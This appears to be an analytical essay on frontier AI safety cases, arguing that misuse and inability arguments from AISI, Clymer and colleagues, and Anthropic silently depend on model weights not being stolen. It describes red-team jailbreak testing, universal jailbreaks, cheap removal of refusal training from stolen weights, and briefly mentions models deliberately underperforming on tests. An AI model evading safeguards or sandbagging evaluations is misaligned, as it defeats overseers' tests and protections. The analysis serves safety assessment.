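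If the weights are stolen, the person who attacks with the model may not be the one who improved it. Anyone able to steal well-guarded weights is unlikely to be an amateur on a small budget. Suppose a state steals the model, trains it on a private collection of software vulnerabilities and then loses control of the improved copy, which ends up on a criminal forum. A non-expert can now use a model that experts have improved. Testers who tried only the improvements a non-expert could make would have missed this risk, so they need to test what the least skilled user could do with a model improved by the most capable actor likely to obtain it.

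A well-resourced nation state is already in the template's top tier, so by definition no model can uplift it. But it might still use the model to attack many more targets at once. Goemans and colleagues list larger and more frequent attacks as a subject for further research.

Improving a model's cyber capability can cost little. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested a model with openly available weights on exercises from a hacking competition for high-school students. It solved an average of 58 per cent of them in one attempt. Using eight hours on a high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36, they improved on that baseline by more than 40 per cent. If evaluators had tested only the original setup against a danger threshold of, say, 70 per cent, the model would have passed, but a thief could have pushed it over the threshold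 at that same cost.

The largest gain came from having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, which an API customer could do too. Further training on 33 of the model's own successful solutions also helped, and that kind of training usually requires the weights. Some of the improvement depended on repeated attempts, which a real target may prevent, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords. But Wei and colleagues ruled out outside help and used a tiny budget, so a skilled thief could probably achieve more. Their experiment involved one model and fairly easy exercises, but it is good evidence that testing a model as released can understate the capability a thief would have.

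A thief also has time to improve the stolen model. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators follow public leaderboards to learn which new techniques improve similar models. If a technique takes the developer's model over the threshold, the developer can restrict its own service, but the thief can apply the technique to the stolen copy. For C2.1 to hold after a theft, the threshold therefore has to leave room for future improvements from the start. If the tests cover the changes a capable thief could make and the threshold leaves that margin, this branch doesn't need the weight-security premise (S).

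### Why the branch on novel attacks still needs security

Evaluators can't design tests for attacks that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues support the claim about novel attacks (C2.2) with evidence that the developer can respond if such attacks appear, rather than evidence that the model can't carry them out. The developer monitors how people use the model and what attackers are doing generally, revises the safety case if it finds a new risk, and can quickly take the system offline in an emergency.

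After a theft, the developer may still notice a new kind of attack in the outside world and revise the safety case, but taking its own service offline does not affect the stolen copy. C2.2 therefore requires the developer to still control every copy that matters, which means it depends on S.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expand C2.2 with invented details that make the dependence easier to see. In their version, the developer can detect a novel attack and take the AI offline within seven days. Detection and shutdown each take at most one day, which leaves the rest of the week for revising the safety case. They add a claim, based on the record of past attacks, that an AI-enabled novel attack would not cause more than $1 billion of damage in seven days. But that figure limits the total damage only if the model is unavailable after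 day seven. If someone is using a stolen copy, the harm can continue after that.

The claim that "the AI system will be taken offline" could hide the problem because "the AI system" is ambiguous. If the phrase means the developer's service, the claim remains true after a theft, but taking the service offline no longer limits the harm. The claim is false if the phrase means the model wherever it runs. A reviewer should ask which meaning the author intends.

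Barrett and colleagues also explain that a successful defeater leaves the claim it attacks either unsupported or false, depending on the defeater's type, and leaves every claim above that one unsupported. C1.1 needs both branches, so a theft that defeats C2.2 leaves C1.1 unsupported even if C2.1 is still well supported. The inability case as a whole still has the form "if S, then C1.1".

Adding S to the argument could make high confidence in the conclusion harder to reach. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95 per cent confidence in a small fragment of the case, with seven independent components, requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each. If S were one of the components, a reviewer's doubts about it would limit confidence in the conclusion, however good the monitoring was.

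A developer may be able to avoid this if its model is weak. Goemans and colleagues note that earlier language models had not led to novel cyberattacks, and they call it speculative whether later ones would. The developer could argue that a model that fails even at simple, familiar attacks is very unlikely to invent a new one. That would extend the inability argument to C2.2, which would then no longer need S, but the developer would need evidence that failing at simple, familiar attacks predicts failing to invent new ones.

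### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the template and similar work on frontier AI from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. One complaint is that C2.2 goes from a claim to evidence without an argument connecting them. The missing argument matters for weight security. To explain why an emergency protocol shows that novel attacks pose no risk, an author would need a side-claim that shutting down the service stops the attacker from using the model. Stolen weights are an obvious objection once that side-claim is stated.

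Feakins and colleagues also object to the scope of these safety cases. Most focus on the decision to deploy and base the claim of safety on tests at that point finding nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one part of the argument. They don't apply the point to weight theft, but it fits well. The weights exist before launch, so a thief could take them during training or testing, and a safety case that starts at deployment might not cover that risk.

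Another objection is that the work should not be divided into separate cases, such as one for the first stage of training, because the stages affect each other and a safety case should assess the whole system. This objection would also apply to moving weight security into a separate case and then ignoring it.

The best reply is that Goemans and colleagues never presented the template as a complete safety case. They say it concentrates on deployment decisions and that assurance before deployment matters too. In an accompanying post, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, AISI calls the template a proof of concept and says a full case would also cover matters such as the organisation's safety culture and staff training. The expansion by Barrett and colleagues shows that authors can add the missing argument under C2.2 without abandoning the template. *Understanding as an Explicit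 and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes separate component cases within an overarching one as typical safety practice.

This answers most of the criticism of scope, since a template for one part of a case doesn't have to argue the other parts. But it doesn't justify omitting S, because C2.2 depends on S and is within the part that Goemans and colleagues chose to argue.

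### Inability arguments since 2024

In its 2024 plans for safety cases, AISI judged that the models of the time lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments from capability tests were therefore enough. By 2025, Wei and colleagues reported that models were steadily improving at cybersecurity tasks, and their experiment showed how much a small budget could raise a score. A developer with a new model in 2026 can't rely on the 2024 conclusion and has to run the tests again, using the improvements now available to attackers.

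In its post on the template, AISI says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as the model's score approaches the threshold, because small errors start to matter. The tasks may not represent real attacks well, the threshold may be in the wrong place, or the model may be deliberately underperforming. If the threshold is the 40 per cent of exercises that apprentices solve, a score of 5 per cent leaves plenty of room for such errors, but a score of 38 per cent leaves almost none. A thief who improved the stolen model would also reduce this margin.

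AISI expects developers of more capable models to argue from safeguards as well. If they relied on API safeguards, the branch on conventional attacks would also depend on S.

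## A published safety case for safeguards against misuse

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe what an argument from safeguards could look like for a model too capable for an inability argument. The team came from AISI, MIT, Redwood Research (an AI safety research group) and MATS (a training programme for AI safety researchers). In their example, a hypothetical developer has already found that its AI assistant, without safeguards, would give meaningful help to someone attempting large-scale harm.

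The paper uses the results of safeguard tests to estimate risk, so a reader can trace how a hypothetical theft of the model's weights would affect each claim and the estimate.

### The four main claims

The top claim, C0, is that the assistant does not increase the risk from some class of harm, X, above a threshold T. The threshold is an expected amount of harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year. The paper leaves X open, though its examples include computer viruses and pathogens. Three claims support C0:

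- C1: The only way the assistant could raise the risk above T is by helping novices along one route to harm, pathway Y.
- C2: If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk through Y stays below T.
- C3: The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the assistant is deployed.

C2 is a conditional conclusion. Clymer and colleagues argue that its condition holds in a separate claim, C3, instead of assuming it.

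Most of the detail is under C2. The developer commits to correcting the deployment within one month of finding that the risk is too high (C2.1). Its tests put a cautious upper bound on the risk one month ahead (C2.2), and that bound is currently below T (C2.3). The safety case defines a novice as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts someone as making an attempt only if they spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

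The assistant has six safeguards. The developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, checks users' identities, runs classifiers on requests and answers, and bans persistent offenders and reports the worst to the authorities. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them. Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

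### How the red team measures evasion time

The main test measures how long it takes to get harmful answers out of the assistant. Threat experts first write harmful requests that represent the stages of pathway Y. A red team, paid by the developer to get round the safeguards, then tries to get as many of them answered as possible. Its members can reword a request, split it into parts or start with the easiest. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). For each tester, a curve shows how many requests they got answered for the time they spent on evasion.

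Banning testers would interrupt the test, so the developer instead tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. A second red team sets the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods the testers can't use.

If the developer retrained only once a day, a tester who found a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that works on any request, could use it on the whole set of requests before the next update. So in the test, the developer also retrains after every three fulfilled requests. Experts in the example judge that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three a day.

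The developer wants any error to make the assistant look more dangerous than it is, so it hires skilled testers, pays bonuses for success and excludes anyone with shares in the company. The testers can use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks for sale on the dark web, and they keep testing after launch. The developer combines the testers' curves into E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. E(r) is a random variable because some people are faster than others.

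Davies, one of the co-authors, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, though testers still broke every model. A few hours of expert work can still be a useful barrier, because a jailbreak that the developer soon patches does not give a novice months of help.

### From evasion time to risk

The *uplift model* estimates how much harm the assistant adds. It compares three situations: no assistant ("none"), an assistant without safeguards ("pre", for pre-mitigation) and an assistant with them ("post"). The uplift U is the difference between the risk with the safeguarded assistant and the risk with none:

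U(post) = R(post) − R(none)

Threat experts estimate the number of attempts a year, a, and the damage from each success, D. They also estimate how long novices are willing to keep trying, described by the probability density f(t), and the chance of success after time t, p(t). The two risks are then:

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Each integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds, given how long different novices persist. Multiplying it by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the expected damage per year.

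The paper's equation for R(none) uses p_pre, the chance of success with an unsafeguarded assistant. This appears to be a misprint, since the paper defines p_none for the case with no assistant. With p_pre, the "existing" risk would already include the full help of an unsafeguarded assistant. Safeguards can only slow a novice down in this model, so the uplift could never be positive, and every assistant would pass.

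The last equation brings in the red team's result. Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time when nothing gets in the way:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a novice would make r requests in time r/Q. Safeguards add E(r), the time spent evading them, so the novice reaches the same chance of success later, or not at all if they run out of patience first.

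In an example with invented figures, novices make ten attempts a year, each success causes $1 billion of damage, and everyone gives up after 20 weeks. Without an assistant, 1 per cent of attempts succeed. With an unsafeguarded assistant, the chance of success grows by 0.2 percentage points a week and reaches 4 per cent. The safeguards force novices to spend half their time evading them, so in 20 weeks they make ten weeks' progress and have a 2 per cent chance of success.

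| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | $100 million | None |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | $200 million | $100 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 4% | $400 million | $300 million |

If the developer has set T at an uplift of $150 million a year, it can deploy the assistant with its safeguards but not without them.

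Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes, among other things, that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. They accept that some of the assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. They also argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none.

### Where the case depends on weight security

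The paper's text, including its appendices, never mentions weight theft. The closest it comes is in the introduction, which sets aside arguments about openly released models. The safety case still depends on the weight-security premise (S), and C3 is where a reader would expect to find it.

C3 has two lines of evidence. One refers to the developer's procedures, which cover the developer's own actions. The other is a single sentence about everyone else, stating that no outsider seems likely to be "motivated and capable of removing safeguards". The sentence specifies no type of attacker, time period or security control. By comparison, the claim that the red team is more competent than a typical novice has five lines of evidence.

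The paper labels the sentence as evidence, but it is a judgement without a source and so very close to an assumption. This is forgivable because the paper is only an example. Several other claims cite only "expert assessment", and a real developer would have to supply the details. But a developer who followed the example closely could end up with a thorough account of its red team and one sentence on security.

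"Removing safeguards" could mean breaking into the developer's systems and switching off the classifiers. The sentence may not refer to theft, since copying the weights leaves the classifiers running.

Either way, the judgement is doubtful for a model this capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the weights of closed models as attractive targets for everyone from amateur hackers to states, and cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Criminals already break into companies that run AI systems. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that intruders reached the development machines of an AI infrastructure company and obtained datasets and other AI-related data, though it does not mention the weights of a leading model.

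The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, which supports the judgement. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the leaks RAND counted, because someone with legitimate access can leak a model without anyone stealing it. But a careful thief would also leave no public record, and the developer's model in the example is more dangerous than most models up to that date, so it is perhaps more worth stealing.

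C1 doesn't fill the gap. Its evidence is an expert assessment of tests that show what the assistant can do and for whom. These tests can show that the assistant gives little help to skilled attackers, but not who might obtain the weights.

The omission can be traced to the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which states that it does not cover safeguards against model theft. The paper follows that document's five-step method but does not repeat the exclusion. The document also suggests that developers state which attackers they have considered and any assumptions they are making, so a sentence on theft would have fitted easily into the first step. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead treats securing the weights as part of its work on misuse.

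### What a theft does to the numbers

Suppose someone steals the weights at the start of the year, removes the refusals with further training and posts the result online. Only one of the six safeguards, refusal training, is in the weights, and undoing it can be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study in which researchers removed the safety training of a large open model for less than $200 of computing.

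For anyone using the copy, E(r) is zero for every r. The last equation of the uplift model then becomes:

p_post(r/Q) = p_pre(r/Q)

The two success functions are now the same, so R(post) equals R(pre). In the invented example, if all the novices switch to the copy, their chance of success rises from 2 to 4 per cent and the uplift from $100 million to $300 million a year, which is twice the threshold.

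Setting up the copy would take some time, but this hardly changes the result. If each novice spent a week on it, they would still have 19 weeks of unobstructed work and a 3.8 per cent chance of success, for an uplift of $280 million. The novice only has to set up the copy once, whereas the time spent on evasion on the developer's service keeps growing because the developer keeps patching.

The number of novices who get the copy matters much more. If a share s of them use it and the rest stay with the API, the uplift in millions of dollars is:

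U = 100 + 200s

It reaches the $150 million threshold when s is 25 per cent. If a theft gave the copy to one novice in ten, C0 would therefore still be true in this example, although the argument for it would have failed.

C0 is about expected harm, so even a chance of theft counts against it. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance at the start of each year that someone steals the weights and every novice gets a copy. The expected uplift in the first year is $120 million, which is acceptable. But a copy stolen in one year is still available the next. By the third year, the chance that a theft has happened is about 27 per cent (1 minus 0.9 cubed), and the expected uplift is about $154 million. The developer would then have crossed its threshold even though its safeguards, security and red-team results had not changed.

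Nobody can measure that 10 per cent reliably, and Hunter made a similar point about attacks on railway equipment. A reviewer can still use the calculation in reverse. In this example, the developer needs the chance that the weights are stolen and widely shared to stay below 25 per cent over the model's whole life, so the reviewer can ask whether the security evidence supports a figure comfortably below that.

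Stealing a model's weights adds more risk when its API safeguards are strong. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's report on tests of four leading models, put the cost of a universal jailbreak below $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found none below an estimated $14,000. If a novice can jailbreak a model for $300, stealing it adds little to the harm that novice can do. If jailbreaks are expensive and the developer patches them quickly, the safeguards account for much more of the difference between R(pre) and R(post), and a theft removes that difference entirely for anyone with the copy.

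### Why the one-month response fails

Clymer and colleagues planned for a sudden collapse of the safeguards. They simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak appears and the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. The risk rises gradually, because novices need time to use the extra help, and then levels off at a higher rate. With their example parameters, it crosses T three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that responds within one month acts well before then.

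The simulation is also a fair picture of the first few months after a stolen copy becomes public. In both cases, novices get the full help of the unsafeguarded assistant, and attempts already under way speed up. The simulation holds the number of attempts constant, which might be too optimistic if news of the theft draws in new people.

After a jailbreak, the developer can improve the safeguards, and if that fails, it can restrict access until it finds a solution. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the paper, likewise suggests improving the safeguards or otherwise modifying the deployment. None of these changes affect the stolen copy. Its users continue after the first month, and after the third month the risk passes T and stays above it.

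Developers rely on this kind of control. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude, including in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic was able to discover the misuse partly because it runs Claude on a closed system that it oversees.

The wording of C2.1 determines whether a theft affects it. In the full safety case, the developer promises to "correct deployments" within one month, which it can still do after a theft by shutting down its own service. In the executive summary, the developer promises to correct the deployment so that risk falls below the threshold, which it may be unable to do after a theft, however quickly it acts.

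The developer also has to notice the theft before the month begins. The red team may help with this. Its members can search the internet and black markets for anything a novice could find, and the paper's rules say they should have at least as much access to the model as novices do. If a stolen copy were on sale, a red team that followed this rule would buy it, get every request answered and report an evasion time near zero. The risk estimate would jump, and the developer would know that something was wrong. But if the copy circulated only in a private group, the red team would keep attacking the API and reporting that the safeguards worked.

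Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works poorly for harms that happen faster than the developer can respond, and they leave these for future work. Theft of the model's weights creates the same problem for slow harms, because a novice who needs six months to do damage can use the stolen copy the whole time.

### Each claim after the theft

Whether C2 or C3 fails depends on what "the safeguards stay in place" means. It could mean that they stay in place on the developer's own service, or that they protect every running copy of the model. The effects of the public theft described above are:

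| Claim | If "in place" means on the developer's service | If it means on every running copy |
|---|---|---|
| C0: Risk does not rise above T | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| C1: Only pathway Y matters | Unaffected, unless someone improves the copy | Unaffected, unless someone improves the copy |
| C2: With safeguards in place, risk stays below T | Unsupported | Unaffected |
| C2.1: The developer corrects its deployment within a month | Unaffected | Unaffected |
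| C2.2: The tests put an upper bound on the risk | Unsupported | Unaffected |
| C2.3: The bound is below T, and timely corrections keep the risk there | Unsupported | Unaffected |
| C3: Safeguards stay in place | Unaffected | Refuted |

On the first reading, C3 holds because the classifiers are still running at the API. But C2 then means that safeguards on the service are enough to limit the risk, and the tests behind it measured only people using the service. On the second reading, C2 holds because it describes a world without unprotected copies, but C3 is false because such a copy exists. The developer can therefore word the claims so that either one holds, but not both, and C0 needs both.

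C0 is unsupported rather than refuted, because the actual risk may still be below T, for instance if few novices get the copy. But under the paper's assumptions, the developer already knows that the assistant would be dangerous without its safeguards, so there is a real possibility that C0 is false.

The evidence for C1 would still apply to the stolen copy as it was on the day of the theft, because the developer tested the assistant without safeguards. As with the inability template, the tests wouldn't cover a copy that the thief had since improved, so C1 would then become unsupported too.

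### The defence that the case covers only novices using an API

The likely reply is that weight theft is outside the paper's subject. The paper covers protections on AI assistant APIs and defines the attackers as inexperienced individuals with less than $30,000. Such a person is unlikely to break into a well-defended data centre. For novices who use the API, the evasion time the red team measured still applies, even if a foreign intelligence service has its own copy of the weights.

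Companies divide the work in a similar way. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, they prepare separately in their safety frameworks for misuse through the API, weight theft, and models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A paper on one of these subjects can reasonably leave the others to specialists.

This defence works for many thefts. A state that steals a model for its own analysts has little reason to share it with amateurs and good reasons to keep it secret, so no novice would have an unsafeguarded assistant. The state might do a great deal of harm itself, but if the tests behind C1 are right, the model does not help skilled attackers enough to push this class of risk above T.

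The defence is much weaker if the copy spreads, because a novice could then get the weights from someone else without having to steal them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale. Clymer and colleagues already accept the same reasoning about jailbreaks. People who discover a jailbreak after launch may not want to misuse the model themselves, they explain, but may share it with novices who do. There is no obvious reason for a safety case to count shared jailbreaks but ignore shared weights.

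A novice might struggle to run a very large model, but the cost of the answers is unlikely to stop them. Three requests a day for 20 weeks, at 2,000 tokens per answer, would use 840,000 tokens, which would cost about $4 at the rate RAND gave in 2024. Renting suitable hardware for one person would cost more, because it would sit idle most of the day, but a criminal could run the copy for many customers and charge each a fee.

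The claims are also worded more broadly than the defence. C0 is about the risk from "the AI assistant" and doesn't mention the API, and the evidence for C3 rules out all capable outsiders, not only capable novices. If the case covered only novices at the API, it wouldn't need evidence about other outsiders.

The developer could fix this by adding "through the developer's API" to C0. The argument would still be sound after a theft, but a board would learn only that the service was safe, and would need another document about the model. Or the developer could leave C0 as it is and add a claim under C3 that no attacker of a specified kind will obtain a copy of the model that novices could use. The security team would have to provide evidence for that claim, and until it did, a reviewer could see that part of the case was unfinished.

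## How AI companies have paired a security claim with a misuse claim

In May 2025 Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4 and described the protections around it in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which makes one claim about misuse and another about weight security. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, set two standards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard covered misuse of the service, and the ASL-3 Security Standard covered theft of the weights. (ASL stands for "AI Safety Level", a different scale from RAND's SL1 to SL5.) Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 was this capable, but it couldn't rule it out, so it applied both standards as a precaution.

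### The evidence in each half

In the deployment half, Anthropic concludes that its measures are robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Biosecurity experts had advised it that AI would contribute to such weapons mostly through repeated help over a long time. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which could give someone reliable help for weeks, and made less effort to block single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. The real-time classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also uses slower monitoring to look for jailbreaks that got past them, offers outside researchers rewards for reporting others, and hires firms to search forums and black markets for any on offer. When a new jailbreak turns up, Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers against it within days to weeks.

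The evidence comes from red teams, who tried to beat the classifiers during development, and from researchers in the reward programme, who tried again before launch. They found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic says it identified effective remedies. Anthropic argues the misuse claim at greater length in its separate Deployment Safeguards Report, which refers readers to the ASL-3 report for how the company implemented the two standards.

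The security half addresses the requirement that Anthropic be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic considered six threats: attacks through employees' devices, suppliers' software, offices and cloud servers, attackers turning limited access into wider access, and attackers copying the data out. It added more than 100 controls and describes a few in detail. To get temporary access to the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Only approved software can run on company devices.

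The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 megabytes a second, copying them out would take more than two days, during which security staff might notice. In May 2025 Anthropic called this control preliminary and expected that "over time" the limits would become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

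Most of this evidence shows that Anthropic has put security controls in place, and much less of it shows how they perform under attack. Anthropic mentions simulated break-ins and penetration tests but doesn't report how many there were or whether any testers reached the weights. It holds several general security certificates, and 5.2 per cent of its staff worked on security or closely related jobs, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent that its standard expected. Outside auditors examined the initial design of the controls and suggested important improvements. A reviewer needs more than evidence of a good design, because staff may have switched a control off or granted exceptions to it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem by listing "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps.

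Anthropic ends the deployment half by saying it believes it meets the standard. It ends the security half with planned improvements and no equivalent statement, though it presents both standards as implemented.

Still, Anthropic states far more clearly than the published templates do that its misuse claim depends on its security claim. It explains that someone who stole the weights could get the long, uninterrupted access that its misuse argument is meant to prevent. In a footnote to the deployment standard, it adds that the red-team tests might be impossible to pass if the weights were released. The weight-security premise (S) is therefore a sub-claim here, with its own evidence.

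The report doesn't name anyone who approved the security claim or the misuse claim, or anyone responsible for keeping them consistent. Anthropic had earlier given some indication of who might be responsible for the security claim. According to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026), in October 2024 it planned an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by its leadership, to oversee its security programmes, though the log describes these plans as non-binding.

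### The insider exclusion

The security standard covers hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excludes state programmes that target it specifically, along with about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can exploit previously unknown software flaws. Its stated reason is that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

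A footnote divides employees by their access to the systems that process the weights. A "basic" insider has no such access and is in scope. A "sophisticated" insider has standing access or can request it for a limited time, and is out of scope. The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because the definition depends on access rather than technical skill.

Anthropic had amended this footnote on 14 May 2025, earlier in the same month as the ASL-3 report, to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". If 100 employees could request access to the weights and a foreign intelligence service had recruited one of them, the old wording would exclude at most that one person, while the new wording would exclude all 100.

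AI Lab Watch calls the exclusion dubious. It probably applies to many employees, and a company that is vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders, since outsiders can often hack an insider. AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic made the change because it would soon have had to meet the old standard and couldn't.

The point about hacking is good but not conclusive. A dishonest employee can do nearly everything that someone controlling their laptop can do, and can also touch the security key, make up a convincing reason and choose a friendly colleague to approve the request. A company could stop most hackers who take over an employee's account and still fail to stop the employee. Anthropic's two-person rule is partly meant to stop such hackers. But it is unclear from the wording whether the security claim covers a criminal gang that takes over the account of an employee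 with access, because the gang is in scope and the employee is not.

The timing fits AI Lab Watch's explanation of Anthropic's motive but doesn't prove it. In its policy log, Anthropic calls the change a "minor revision" and gives no reason for it, referring readers to the policy's changelog for details. In the ASL-3 report, the company adds only that it is committed to further strengthening its protections against insiders as it prepares for higher security levels. Its stated reason for excluding states doesn't apply to insiders. A state with its own weapons scientists may gain little from the model, but an ordinary employee with access to the weights could gain as much as any other novice, or could pass the weights to one.

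### Routes that the security claim leaves open

The misuse claim is about people with basic technical training. For that claim to matter, these people must not get the weights by any route. The security claim covers only some of the routes:

| How a small extremist group might get the weights | Position under the 2025 security standard |
|---|---|
| The group breaks into Anthropic itself | In scope |
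| A criminal gang steals a copy and sells it | In scope |
| An employee without access to the weights finds a way to copy them | In scope |
| An employee who can request access leaks a copy | Out of scope |
| A state steals a copy in a targeted attack, then leaks, sells or loses it | Out of scope |

Anthropic's reason for excluding states does not cover the case in the last row, because an extremist who later gets a state's copy of a model could benefit from it even if the model is useless to the state's own weapons programme. Clymer and colleagues' safety case had the same gap. AI Lab Watch pointed it out in 2025, noting that weights stolen by a sophisticated attacker could spread if the thief sold, published or carelessly stored them, and that companies avoided discussing this.

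The argument could close this gap by adding a claim that no attacker excluded from the security claim would let stolen weights reach anyone else. This is fairly plausible for an intelligence service, though someone might steal the weights from it. It is much less plausible for an employee, who may well be stealing the weights to sell or publish them. Anthropic's ASL-3 report neither argues for this added claim nor states it as an assumption.

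A claim to resist "most attackers" also does not establish S, which requires that nobody of the specified kind succeeds. If 200 groups try to steal the weights and 99 per cent of them fail, two groups have a copy. The claim is still a reasonable description of a security programme, and probably more honest than a claim to resist all attackers.

### Four companies in summer 2025

By August 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic in saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. All four said they had responded with safeguards on their services and security for the weights. The middle columns of the table set out what each company claimed that summer, largely as AI Lab Watch reported and quoted it. The last column gives a later position for each. It draws on a December 2025 comparison of company policies by METR, a research organisation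 that tests AI models (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025), and on an account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

| Company and models | Misuse claim, summer 2025 | Security claim, summer 2025 | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Classifiers make the service robust to persistent misuse; published evidence | Highly protected against most attackers; excludes targeted state attacks and insiders with access | August 2026: similar scope, ten controls listed |
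| OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Classifiers; published evidence | Risks "sufficiently minimized"; no attackers named | December 2025: framework requires "appropriate security controls" during development |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Classifiers; almost no detail | Security at RAND's SL2 | December 2025: version 3.0 of its framework includes weight security |
| xAI: Grok 4 | "Filters"; no explanation of what they are | Enough to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor" | December 2025: its risk framework includes weight security |

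AI Lab Watch found Google DeepMind's security claim entirely credible and xAI's very implausible, but DeepMind's security claim doesn't support its misuse claim well. SL2 covers only opportunistic attempts, and AI Lab Watch thinks SL3 was appropriate for models of that time, since a criminal gang could steal the weights and publish them. If xAI had the security it claimed, that would stop such a gang, but xAI offered no evidence for it. On the day xAI made the claim, the press reported that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations. No weights were stolen in that incident, but it gives little reassurance about xAI's security.

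OpenAI was much clearer about who makes the decision. *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 announcement, explains that before deployment, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Staff describe the safeguards and the evidence for them in a Safeguards Report. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the report, judges the remaining risk and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

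The announcement doesn't mention weight theft. The framework does require security controls, but a separate AI Lab Watch post describes its "High" security standard as covering sensible themes too vaguely for anyone to tell whether a company meets it. OpenAI didn't specify which attackers the standard is meant to stop. A reader could therefore find out who had accepted the security claim, but not exactly what the claim was.

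Some companies also reserve the right to lower their safeguards. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, though it would first confirm that the situation had changed and announce the adjustment. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had similar clauses in 2025, but xAI did not. Anyone writing a safety case that relies on one of these policies for S needs to check that the policy will still apply for as long as the weights could be stolen.

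One defence of these limited claims is that the security needed for stronger ones would be too burdensome. AI Lab Watch accepts that real assurance would require SL5 but doesn't think even a safety-focused company should adopt it alone, partly because less careful rivals would then rush ahead. This is a reasonable argument for accepting a risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A company that relied on it could still publish the conditional conclusion and name the attackers it can't stop.

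### Weight security in Anthropic's Risk Reports

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and began publishing Risk Reports, which cover all its models and appear every three to six months. It also publishes a system card with each new model. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), system cards mainly assess what a model can do, while Risk Reports also cover the security controls and safeguards around it. The argument about weight security is therefore in the latest Risk Report, which may be older than the newest model.

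The February report improves on the 2025 argument by including theft in the main claim. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither their products nor "theft of model weights" will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It says it has made such an argument for known chemical and biological weapons. If S failed, Anthropic could no longer say that its conclusion held.

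Anthropic lists eight ways someone might get sustained help with a weapon, one of which it redacts. Two of the eight involve theft. In the fifth, the person who wants the weapon steals the weights, which Anthropic says would be very challenging for most attackers. In the sixth, somebody else steals the weights and makes a version without safeguards widely available. AI Lab Watch had accused companies of avoiding this possibility.

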